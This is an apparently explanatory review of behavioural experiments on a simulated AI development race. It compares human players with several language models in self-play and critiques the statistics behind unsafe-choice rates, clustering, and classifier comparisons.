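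Players therefore seem to have reacted mostly to their opponent's last move. They may have been retaliating, copying a choice that seemed to work, or trying to avoid falling further behind. The regressions can't distinguish between these motives.

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the behaviour of players who were behind to fear of falling behind, but money is another possible motive. A loser cannot suffer a setback, so these players have a reason to choose Unsafe even if they have given up on winning. After the race, the researchers asked participants to explain their choices in their own words, but the public data do not include these answers.

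### How Unsafe play produces a lead

Both players play the same number of rounds, and each Unsafe choice adds an extra half step, so the progress gap depends only on how often each has chosen Unsafe:

progress gap = (own Unsafe choices − opponent's Unsafe choices) ÷ 2.

The winner of a race is therefore always the player who chose Unsafe more often. Pham and colleagues report that human winners played Unsafe 16.0 points more often than losers. Only the size of this difference is informative, because its direction follows from the rules and isn't evidence of how winning or losing affects people. In a race of average length, 16 points is about one and a half extra Unsafe choices, or a lead of about three-quarters of a step.

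Fernández Domingos and Han also found that the unsafe rates of winners and losers in the same race were positively correlated, and that this correlation increased with the risk cap. Some correlation would appear even if players ignored each other, because the winner's rate is always the higher of the two, and the larger and smaller of two independent numbers are usually correlated. If both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.5. This does not explain why the correlation was stronger at higher caps, which could mean that players influenced each other more when the risk was greater.

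The same problem affects comparisons between leaders and players who are behind. If one player in a pair chooses Unsafe 80% of the time and the other 40%, regardless of who is ahead, then after one round there is a 48% chance that the first player leads (0.8 × 0.6), an 8% chance that the second does (0.2 × 0.4), and a 44% chance that they are level. Over many such pairs, the first type of player would make up 86% of the leaders. In round two, leaders would therefore choose Unsafe 74% of the time and players who were behind 46%, even though nobody had reacted to the gap.

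This bias could hide a real tendency to play Unsafe when behind, because people who like Unsafe tend to become leaders, which makes leaders look less safe. Adding the first-round choice to the regression, as a rough measure of how much a player likes Unsafe, moves the estimated effect of the gap from −0.238 to −0.296, which is consistent with this bias. So the lack of a negative effect in the simpler regressions is not good evidence against this tendency. The first-round choice is only one decision, so controlling for it probably removes only part of the bias.

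Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that every choice depends on the whole history of the race and that their regressions show associations rather than causes, so the word "drives" in their title is too strong. Experimenters could test the causal claim by giving randomly chosen players a head start of a step or two. Leaders and followers would then differ only by chance in how much they liked Unsafe, so any later difference in their choices would have to come from the gap between them.

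### Earlier experiments on tournaments

The idea that people take more risks when they are behind comes from research on tournaments, contests in which rewards depend on how competitors rank. In many of these, the risk is in how well a competitor will perform. A competitor who is behind may gamble on a long shot because a safe result would lose anyway. But in the race, the extra speed is certain, and the only gamble is whether the winner keeps the money. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) study a risk more like the race's, an action that improves performance immediately but may cause a large loss.

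Position seems to affect risk-taking in tournaments, though the pattern is not always simple. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, had pairs of people choose between a risky and a safe strategy. Their theory predicts that risk-taking depends on the size of any lead and on how closely the two players' risky results are correlated. If both gambles are bound to turn out the same way, a leader can protect the lead by taking the same gamble as the opponent. Participants mostly behaved as predicted. In the race, matching the opponent's choice also always preserves the lead, which is one reason to expect leaders to choose Unsafe after their opponent does.

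Genakos and Pagliero found that professionals competing for large rewards took the most risk when they were just behind the leaders, and less when they were in the lead or far behind. A race between two companies has no middle ranks, but a player could still react differently to being half a step behind than three steps behind. Fernández Domingos and Han's regressions would not detect this, because they assume that, for any given pair of last choices, each extra step changes the odds by the same factor.

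Tournament research may also explain why the gambles did not predict play in the race. In *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee and Wang, 2012), pairs of participants were told partway through a contest how they were doing. When theory called for the risky tactic, 71% of participants chose it, and this held after controlling for ability, gender and risk preference. Risk preference mattered when a player was far ahead and both tactics were equally good. It may therefore matter most when incentives don't favour either option. In the race, the 100-unit prize and the opponent's behaviour usually gave people a strong reason to prefer one choice.

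In some tournaments, people take risks even when they have nothing to gain. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed contests in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the first rounds of the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants played that strategy, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when the researchers stopped showing them what the winners had chosen. Similarly, in the race, the best predictor of a player choosing Unsafe was seeing the opponent choose it. But risk-taking in the race is less clearly excessive, because Unsafe can be the best response to an Unsafe opponent at both the 10% and 60% caps.

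Eriksen and Kvaløy also reduced the number of contestants, and people again took less risk. They could attribute this to competition because the best strategy stayed the same throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han instead kept the competition constant and varied the penalty. They list this among the limitations of their study, along with the short and simplified race, the exploratory status of their main findings, and a risk that falls only on the player who takes it. Yet they recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure. All of their participants had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment did not measure how people choose when that pressure is lower. Measuring this would require a version of the race with a smaller prize, or one in which a company develops its technology alone.

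## How often language models chose Unsafe

Over the first five rounds of the race, the language models that Pham and colleagues compared with people chose Unsafe 17% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model. People chose it 56% of the time. Some models played very differently at different risk caps, so their averages can mislead, while others hardly reacted to the cap.

### The model experiment

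Pham and colleagues used the same two-player rules and three risk caps that people had played under, but ran the races in self-play, with one model playing both companies. Each prompt gave the current round, the risk cap, the public state of the race and, after the first round, both companies' choices in the previous round. Both copies of the model received the same information, and neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The game engine did all the scoring, so a model's poor arithmetic could make it choose badly without introducing errors into the state of the race.

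When a reply didn't follow the required format, the program used a fallback choice. That choice affects every later round, so the researchers marked the whole race as contaminated.

The baseline prompt did not include a persona, which is a sentence used to tell the model what kind of decision-maker it is. The researchers also ran races with personas, but kept those races separate from the baseline.

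The number of models varies by analysis. Five models from OpenAI and Google played 150 baseline races, ten per model at each cap, and made 2,790 decisions in total. The main comparison with people adds Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of seven models with 60 trajectories each, two from each of 30 races. One analysis of playing styles also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, for a total of nine. The paper's list of experiments includes the 150 races but not the Claude races, so it is less clear how the researchers ran those.

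The paper's title refers to "frontier" models, which usually means the most capable ones available. But five of the seven models have "nano", "Flash" or "Flash-Lite" in their names, which OpenAI and Google use for smaller or cheaper versions. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, chose models that companies might plausibly use to run many agents at once, where low cost matters. Still, results for GPT-5-nano are weak evidence of how OpenAI's strongest model would play.

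There do not seem to be any published tests of newer models in the race. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is a newer paper whose seven authors all worked on the race study, but it uses a different game, in which six players pay into a shared fund to avoid a disaster. It tests five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Its results can't be used to update the unsafe rates, because its players choose how much to contribute and have no rival to overtake.

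### The first five rounds

The table gives the average unsafe rate over rounds one to five, with the three caps combined. Each model's figure covers 60 trajectories, and the figure for people covers the 340 participants with complete records.

| Players | Unsafe rate, rounds one to five |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
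| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Four of the seven models chose Unsafe less often than people did, although GPT-5.4-nano's rate was only 2 percentage points lower. The three Gemini models chose it more often. The developer doesn't fully explain these differences, because the rates of OpenAI's two nano models were 37 points apart. Capability doesn't seem to fully explain them either. The two Claude models had low rates, but GPT-5-nano, one of the cheapest models in the test, had the lowest.

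### Rates by risk cap

Pham and colleagues list how often the five models from OpenAI and Google chose Unsafe at each cap. Each model's figure is an average over 20 players in ten races. The figures for people are Fernández Domingos and Han's averages from round two onward.

| Players | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | Change from 10% to 90%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |
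| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |
| People, from round two on | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |

The models' rates probably cover entire races, though the paper does not specify which rounds they include. They can't cover only the first five rounds, because twenty players make exactly 100 choices in five rounds, so every rate would be a whole percentage, and some are not. Covering entire races would also explain why GPT-5-nano averages 14% across the three caps but 17% over the first five rounds. In that case, it must have chosen Unsafe less often later in the race.

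The three Gemini models' rates of choosing Unsafe varied with the cap much more than people's did. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell by 46 points from the lowest cap to the highest, compared with about 8 points for people. GPT-5-nano's rate rose by 2 points. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was lowest at the middle cap, nearly equal at the other two, and within about 6 points of the human rate at all three.

None of the five language models showed a drop close to the one the evolutionary model predicts, from 98% Unsafe at the 60% cap to 2% at the 90% cap. The Gemini models moved in the predicted direction, but at the 90% cap they still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which lowered their payoffs. For example, if two copies of Gemini 3 Flash make identical choices at that cap, with the average unsafe rate of 53.9%, they tie in a nine-round race. Each has a 49% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of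 about 33 units, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

GPT-5-nano's choices did not depend on the cap, but this lowered its payoff much less. On the same assumptions, its expected payoff is about 59 units at the 10% cap, compared with 61 for two players who always choose Unsafe, and about 52 at the 90% cap. A model that mostly plays Safe can do well at every cap without accounting for the risk if it only plays against a copy of itself, but it would usually lose the prize to a faster rival.

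### What Claude Opus 5's average hides

Pham and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in essentially every decision at the low cap and in essentially none at the high one, so its average rate of 33% does not mean it was moderately cautious throughout.

The paper does not tabulate the model's rates by cap, but they can be inferred. If its 60 trajectories were divided equally among the three caps, an unsafe rate of 100% at the 10% cap and 0% at the other two would give the reported average of 33%. Both companies would then have chosen Unsafe throughout the ten races at the 10% cap and Safe throughout the other twenty, so no single race would have had a rate near 33%.

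The average also doesn't show how much risk the model took. One can compare this pattern with a hypothetical model that chooses Unsafe in one-third of rounds at every cap, assuming every race ends in a tie and so exposes both players to a setback.

| Risk cap | Setback chance if Unsafe only at the 10% cap | Setback chance if Unsafe one-third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% |
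| 90% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 3.3% | 17.8% |

Both models choose Unsafe 33% of the time, but the second is more than five times as likely to lose everything. The inferred pattern is also profitable, because at every cap it matches whichever of Always Safe and Always Unsafe earns more for two identical players.

This reading conflicts with another result in the paper. The researchers sort trajectories into groups with similar choices and positions, and report that all of Opus 5's fall into two groups that open with both players choosing Safe. If Opus 5 opened every race with Safe, it can't have chosen Unsafe in essentially every decision at the low cap. Even if it chose Unsafe in every later round there, its rate at that cap would be 80% over the first five rounds. The average across the caps would then be about 27%, unless it also chose Unsafe fairly often at the 60% cap.

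Other results in the paper support the inferred pattern. A second grouping, which takes the first choice into account, puts exactly two-thirds of Opus 5's trajectories in a group labelled cautious starters and the other third in a group described as aggressive starters or reciprocators. A random forest, which the researchers also used on the human data, predicted the model's choices after round one perfectly without using the round number or the progress gap. The description of the first grouping may therefore be wrong, but settling this would require the records of the individual races.

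Even a perfect split between caps would not show how Opus 5 treats a rival, because two copies that always choose alike give each other nothing to respond to. Huynh and colleagues similarly note that in self-play, a model that weighs the stakes can look the same as one that follows a fixed rule. So they varied the risk and also had models play alongside scripted partners and other models. Pham and colleagues varied the risk but not the opponent.

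### Testing whether models respond differently to risk

The five models in the table by cap seem to respond differently to risk. To test this, Pham and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to their baseline choices. The first regression included each model's overall tendency to choose Unsafe but not the cap. The second allowed the effect of the cap to differ between models, and it fits much better (χ² = 354.7, 10 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 4 × 10^−70).

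The chi-squared statistic measures the improvement in fit, and the degrees of freedom count the additional quantities that the more detailed regression estimates. Here the count matters, because it indicates which regressions the researchers compared:

| What the regression allows | Quantities for five models and three caps |
|---|---|
| A separate tendency for each model, no effect of the cap | 5 |
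| A separate tendency for each model, and one effect of the cap shared by all | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| A separate rate for each model at each cap | 5 × 3 = 15 |

A test of whether the models respond differently should compare the last two regressions, which would give 15 − 7 = 8 degrees of freedom. The reported 10 is 15 − 5, so the test seems to combine the effect of the cap that all five models share with the differences between them. The statistic could therefore be very large even if raising the cap made all five models safer by the same amount.

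Pham and colleagues conclude that the five models do not all respond to risk in the same way. That is probably right, but the table of results by cap is better evidence for it than the test is. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time at the 10% cap and 54% of the time at the 90% cap, while GPT-5-nano's rate barely changed. Differences that large are hard to attribute to chance, even with only ten races at each cap.

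The statistic's exact value is also uncertain. Two Gemini models never chose Safe at the 10% cap, and logistic regression has trouble with rates of exactly 100% because they imply infinite odds. The software gave a warning about this, and the researchers describe the statistic as approximate.

### Races with three to five players

Pham and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano race in groups of three, four and five, again with the same model playing every company in a race. Companies that tie for the lead split the prize equally. The speeds, the random ending and the formula for the setback chance stay the same.

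The payoffs from each round need a more general rule, because a company no longer has a single opponent. The researchers took it from Han and colleagues' earlier model. If *k* of the *N* companies choose Safe, the group moves a total of

*D* = *k* + 1.5 × (*N* − *k*) steps.

As before, the companies divide 4 units by speed and Safe costs 1 unit, so the payoffs are

Safe: 4/*D* − 1

Unsafe: 1.5 × 4/*D*.

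When one of two companies chooses Safe and the other chooses Unsafe, *D* is 2.5, and the rule gives the familiar payoffs of 0.6 and 2.4. A caption in the paper leaves out the factor of 1.5 for Unsafe, but the equations in the text include it.

The 4 units stay the same however many companies share them, and so does the 1-unit cost of Safe. This makes Safe less and less affordable as the group grows:

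| Companies | All choose Safe | All choose Unsafe | The only Safe company | The only Unsafe company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.27 | 1.33 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.43 | 1.09 |

Four companies that all choose Safe earn nothing from the round, and five lose money. Over the whole race, with two players at the 60% cap, a player facing an Always Safe opponent lowers its expected payoff from 59 units to 48.6 by switching from Always Safe to Always Unsafe. With three players, switching while the other two stay Safe raises the expected payoff from 36.3 units to 46.2. Switching is more attractive with three players because a three-way tie gives each company only a third of the prize, while a company that pulls ahead still wins all of it. A larger group therefore gives players a new reason to choose Unsafe, even if they pay no attention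 to the number of rivals.

The researchers ran ten races for each combination of model, group size and cap. That makes 180 races with 6,120 decisions. The table pools all decisions from each set of races.

| Model and group size | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | All caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, 3 players | 17.3% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5-nano, 4 players | 21.2% | 30.3% | 28.8% | 26.8% |
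| GPT-5-nano, 5 players | 20.2% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 3 players | 84.3% | 84.3% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 4 players | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.4% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, 5 players | 80.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 84.0% |

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe most often in groups of four. Its rate rose from 16.2% with three players to 26.8% with four, an increase of about two-thirds, though the paper describes it as roughly doubling. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 83% and 87% when averaged over the caps. Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the group grew, and neither chose Unsafe much less often when the cap was higher.

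The largest difference is between these results and those from the two-player races. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe in about 55% of decisions against one rival and 84% against two. GPT-5-nano's rate was 14% against one rival and 16% against two. Pham and colleagues warn that their multiplayer runs have no matching two-player condition, so the second rival may not explain GPT-5.4-nano's higher rate. The runs also come from mixed sources, and race lengths differed, averaging 9.3 rounds in the two-player baseline and 8.5 in the larger groups.

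The comparison between three, four and five players is better matched. Judging by the number of decisions, each set of ten races lasted 85 rounds in total, whatever the group size. But the payoffs still changed with group size, and the prompts became longer because they described more companies. GPT-5-nano's higher rate in groups of four could be due to the extra rival, the lower payoff for Safe, the longer prompt or chance.

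A cleaner experiment would scale the shared amount and the prize with the number of players. If the shared amount were 2 units per company instead of a fixed 4, each company would earn 1 unit when all chose Safe and 2 when all chose Unsafe, in a group of any size. A prize of 50 units per company would likewise keep each company's share the same when all tied. Winning alone would still be worth more in a larger group, but the cost of Safe would no longer turn a round's earnings into a loss.

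## Similar rates, different patterns of play

Over the first five rounds of the race, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time and people chose it 56% of the time. These similar rates don't establish that the model plays like a person, because they leave out what happened before each choice. They can't show whether a player was responding to the opponent, protecting a lead or choosing at random. Pham and colleagues therefore compared people and models in several ways that use more of the trajectory. They found clear differences in play, but much weaker evidence about the rules players used to choose.

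### Two players with the same rate

Suppose two players each race against an opponent who alternates between Unsafe and Safe. One player uses Conditional Safe, so it opens with Safe and then repeats the opponent's last choice. The other player chooses Unsafe three times and then Safe, whatever the opponent does.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
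| Opponent | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Copying player | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Early player | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Both players have an unsafe rate of 50%, tie with the opponent, earn 9 units from the rounds and face the same chance of a setback. They differ in how they respond to the opponent. The copying player chose Unsafe every time the opponent had just done so and never after the opponent chose Safe. The early player chose Unsafe in one of the three rounds after the opponent chose Unsafe and in one of the two after the opponent chose Safe.

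Sometimes even a full trajectory isn't enough to tell two rules apart. A player who uses Conditional Safe from the start is half a step behind after the opponent chooses Unsafe and level after the opponent chooses Safe. Copying the opponent therefore produces the same choices as choosing Unsafe only when behind, against every opponent. Likewise, Conditional Unsafe is identical to choosing Safe only when ahead. If a player keeps strictly to one of these rules, an observer can't tell from any number of ordinary two-player races whether the player is retaliating or trying to keep up.

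Similar cooperation rates can come from different strategies in other games too. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and chatted with their partner before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points more with a GPT-5.2 chatbot than with another person, but by the last three games the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. An estimated 40% of participants played tit-for-tat with a person and none did with the chatbot, while the estimated share who cooperated unconditionally was 15% with a person and 40% with the chatbot. Anwar and Georgalos caution that these estimates do not cleanly separate the two strategies, because a tit-for-tat player whose partner always cooperates will always cooperate too.

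Short games make it even harder to tell which strategy produced a player's choices. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested how well four simple rules, including tit-for-tat, matched models' play in ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Several rules often fitted the same ten choices, so the researchers reported only which rule a trajectory resembled. Pham and colleagues compared whole trajectories over just five rounds.

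### Groups of similar trajectories

Pham and colleagues looked for common patterns without defining them in advance. They described each player's first five rounds with 15 numbers, three per round: the player's choice, the opponent's choice and the progress gap at the start of the round. They pooled 760 trajectories, 340 from humans and 60 from each of the seven models, and applied HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds groups of closely similar cases and leaves the rest unassigned. They required each group to contain at least 15 trajectories.

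The method produced eleven groups and left 98 trajectories, or 12.9%, unassigned. In the largest group, with 138 trajectories, both players opened with Safe. In the next largest, with 124, both chose Unsafe in round two. All eleven groups included people, although people supplied nearly six times as many trajectories as any one model. GPT-5-nano had 95% of its trajectories in three mostly safe groups. Claude Sonnet 5 had 93% of its trajectories in two groups in which both players opened with Safe.

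The method left 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's trajectories unassigned, the highest share of any population. The model may use many strategies, or its choices may be close to random. Two players can produce 1,024 different histories in five rounds, so a player who tosses a coin each round will rarely repeat one. Its trajectories would be scattered even though it follows a single simple rule.

Conversely, one rule can produce trajectories in several groups. A Conditional Safe player never chooses Unsafe against an Always Safe opponent, but chooses it in four of the first five rounds against an Always Unsafe one. Two people with the same rule can therefore end up in different groups because they faced different opponents. Self-play removes this source of variety because a model faces only itself.

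The groups also depend on which numbers describe each trajectory. A player's progress gap follows from earlier choices, so the choice in round one affects the gap at the start of all four later rounds, while the choice in round five affects none of these gaps. The groups therefore reflect early choices more than late ones. They also reflect the unsafe rate, because five of the 15 numbers are the player's own choices. On the researchers' map, which placed similar trajectories close together, the mostly safe and mostly unsafe trajectories occupied almost entirely separate regions, with a mixed band between them.

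### Telling people and models apart

If people and models play differently, a program should be able to identify who produced a trajectory. Pham and colleagues tested this with a small decision tree, which used a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent chose Safe in round one, to attribute each trajectory to people or to one of the seven models. The tree was right for 38.9% of the trajectories that the researchers had not used to build it.

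The paper compares the tree's score of 38.9% with 12.5%, the success rate of random guessing among eight equally common populations. But people supplied 340 of the 760 trajectories, so a program that always answered "human" would be right 44.7% of the time. If 38.9% is the share of all trajectories that the tree labelled correctly, the tree did worse than that program. The comparison with 12.5% is fair only if the score gives each population equal weight, for example by averaging the eight success rates.

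The tree correctly labelled 96.7% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's trajectories, 63.3% of GPT-5-nano's and only 33.2% of humans', the lowest share for any population. It misattributed 31.7% of GPT-5-nano's trajectories to Claude Opus 5, because both models often started with mutual Safe play.

The researchers attribute this to variety among people, whose play overlaps with that of several models. That is plausible, but the low figure may also come from how the tree weights populations of different sizes. Suppose 34 people (10% of the human sample) and 9 of a model's 60 trajectories (15%) share the same history. A tree that gives every population equal weight would assign all 43 to the model, even though 34 came from people, while an unweighted tree would assign them all to people.

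Even a perfect score would not show that the tree had detected different rules. The tree may be able to identify Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, from its unsafe rate alone, which is the highest of the seven models. A better test would use a tree to separate only GPT-5.4-nano from people. Their average unsafe rates are almost the same, so the tree would have to rely more on the order of choices and the responses to the opponent.

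### Four human types

Pham and colleagues also sorted people into types and then asked which type each model's play most resembled. They described 341 participants with five measures: unsafe rate, response to the opponent, response to the progress gap, tendency to repeat their own last choice, and choice in round one. They then used k-means clustering to divide the participants into four types, which they named cautious starters, aggressive starters or reciprocators, reciprocal catch-up players, and persisters.

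They then assigned each model trajectory to the nearest type. This analysis also covers GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Players | Aggressive starter or reciprocator | Cautious starter | Persister | Reciprocal catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.9% | 39.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 33.3% | 51.7% | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 20.0% |
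| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.7% | 0% | 0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.2% | 14.2% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 77.5% | 0% | 1.7% |

GPT-5.4-nano is the only model with trajectories of all four types, and its mix of types is the closest to people's. About 19% of its trajectories would have to change type to match the human distribution, compared with about 28% for Claude Opus 5 and 60% for GPT-5-nano. The Gemini and GPT-5.6 models have no persisters and three to five times the human share of catch-up players.

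These percentages depend on types that are not very distinct. The silhouette score measures how much closer cases are to their own group than to the next one, with 1 meaning well-separated groups and 0 meaning overlapping groups. It was between 0.24 and 0.32 whether the researchers used three, four or five types, and they describe the types as a noisy, exploratory way to organise the human data. Two of the types have just 19 people each. A random sample of 60 people would contain three or four of each, so small differences in those columns mean little.

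The method assigns every trajectory to a type of human play, even if it resembles none of them. This includes the more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's trajectories that HDBSCAN left unassigned. The measures can also fail when play never varies. If both copies of Gemini 3 Flash choose Unsafe in every round, as they did at the 10% cap, their play doesn't show how either would respond to a Safe choice. The assignment then depends on little more than the model's first choice and its unsafe rate.

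### What predicts the next Unsafe choice

People and models look alike in some simple comparisons. For example, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers by about 20 percentage points among the models pooled together and 16 among people. But the rules guarantee a difference in this direction, so the similarity is little evidence of how either responds during a race.

To study those responses, Pham and colleagues fitted a separate random forest to each population's decisions after round one. The weights reported earlier for people came from this method. It calculates them with SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the factors behind it. Suppose a forest predicts Unsafe with a probability of 56% on average but 66% for a particular decision. If the opponent's last choice accounts for 8 of the extra 10 points and the progress gap for the other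 2, they receive 80% and 20% of the weight for that decision. The researchers averaged the size of these contributions over many decisions, ignoring whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

| Players | Own last choice | Opponent's last choice | Progress gap | Risk cap | Round number | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 48% | 14% | 12% | 20% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 4% | 44% | 16% | 33% | 0.50 |
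| GPT-5.4-nano | 18% | 7% | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 15% | 23% | 35% | 23% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16% | 7% | 13% | 40% | 24% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 14% | 34% | 27% | 17% | 9% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 43% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% | 10% | 0.92 |

The weights in each row add up to 100%, apart from rounding, even when the forest predicts badly, so they need to be read together with balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. The opponent's last choice has about half the weight for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but the forest for people is barely better than guessing, while the one for Sonnet 5 is right most of the time. The regressions by Fernández Domingos and Han also explain little of how people played. The most detailed one has a pseudo-R² of 0.04, where 0 is no better than assigning every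 decision the same probability and 0.2 to 0.4 counts as an excellent fit.

The most important factor is the same for Sonnet 5 and for people, but the rest of the order differs. A player's own last choice ranks second for Sonnet 5 and last for people. Pham and colleagues nevertheless describe Sonnet 5 as the only model whose order of factors matches the human one.

The opponent's last choice has a weight of only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 48% for people. This is the best evidence that the two play differently despite their similar unsafe rates, but it is limited. Both forests predict poorly, and the weights describe only the small part of play that the forests can predict. GPT-5.4-nano has no dominant factor, which would also be true of a model that chose nearly at random.

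The progress gap has the largest weight for GPT-5-nano, at 44%. The forest's balanced accuracy for GPT-5-nano is 0.50 because the model chose Unsafe so rarely that the forest almost always predicted Safe. The forest could still partly identify when GPT-5-nano was more likely to choose Unsafe, as measured by AUC. This is the probability that the forest assigns a higher chance of Unsafe to a randomly selected Unsafe decision than to a randomly selected Safe one. It is 0.82 for GPT-5-nano and 0.62 for people, and guessing would give 0.5. The progress gap's weight doesn't show whether GPT-5-nano took more risk when ahead or when behind, and the gap also contains information about a player's earlier choices.

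For Claude Opus 5, the forest's perfect score is misleading. The model seems to have chosen Unsafe almost always at the 10% cap and almost never at the 90% cap. Both copies did the same, so after round one, either copy's last choice reveals the cap. The forest can make the same prediction from the cap, the opponent's last choice or the model's own last choice, and how it divides the weight among them is largely arbitrary. The 43% for the opponent's last choice is therefore not evidence of reciprocity, as the researchers point out. The same problem could affect Sonnet 5 to a lesser degree if its two copies also tended to choose alike.

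A more direct way to compare rules is to test whether a description of one population's play also predicts another's. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors. People and four models played 300-round games against the same 15 computer opponents. Their win rates followed a similar overall pattern, falling against more complex opponents, although three of the models won more often than people. The researchers then used an automated search to write short programs that predicted each population's next move, and tested every program on the other populations' games. The program written for people predicted people's moves better than the models' programs did, but it predicted the models' moves less well than their own programs did.

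The programs also differed in how they tracked the opponent. The one for people counted how often the opponent had played each move, while the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each move followed another. Wang and colleagues present these programs as hypotheses that fit the data, and do not claim that people or models choose this way. But their study had two advantages over the analyses of the race: its games were about 30 times longer, and everyone faced the same opponents, so a difference in play could not come from having met different partners.

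### Rank in races with three to five players

Larger races have no single progress gap, so Pham and colleagues compared choices by the company's rank before each decision. A Leader has the most steps or is tied for the most, a Trailer is alone in last place, and every other company is in the Middle.

They made this comparison for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, with and without personas. The personas were adapted from the six gambles that human participants had chosen between, and were grouped into low, medium and high willingness to take risks.

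| Model and persona | Leader | Middle | Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, none | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, low risk | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium risk | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, high risk | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, none | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, low risk | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0% (9 decisions) |
| GPT-5.4-nano, medium risk | 95.7% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
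| GPT-5.4-nano, high risk | 99.3% | 100% (4 decisions) | 100% (18 decisions) |

How often GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe depended mainly on its persona, and rank made little difference. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe less often as a Leader than as a Trailer, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With medium-risk and high-risk personas, it chose Unsafe more often as a Leader than as a Trailer.

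The researchers attribute the model's greater risk-taking when ahead to selection, the same bias that makes leads hard to interpret in the human races. They do not conclude that being ahead made the model take more risks. Under the riskier personas, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe often enough for the selection effect to outweigh any tendency to take risks when behind.

Selection could also explain the original pattern, because if nobody has chosen Unsafe yet, all the companies are tied and all count as Leaders. Without a persona, 54% of GPT-5-nano's decisions came from Leaders. With three to five companies in a race, that share would be at most 33% if every race had a single leader. Suppose that in half of all four-player races, every company always chooses Safe, and that in the other half, each company chooses Unsafe 40% of the time whatever its rank. The safe races would have four Leaders each.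 If the other races had two on average, Leaders would choose Unsafe only 13% of the time overall, compared with 40% for companies in the Middle or last place, even though rank had no effect on any company's choices.

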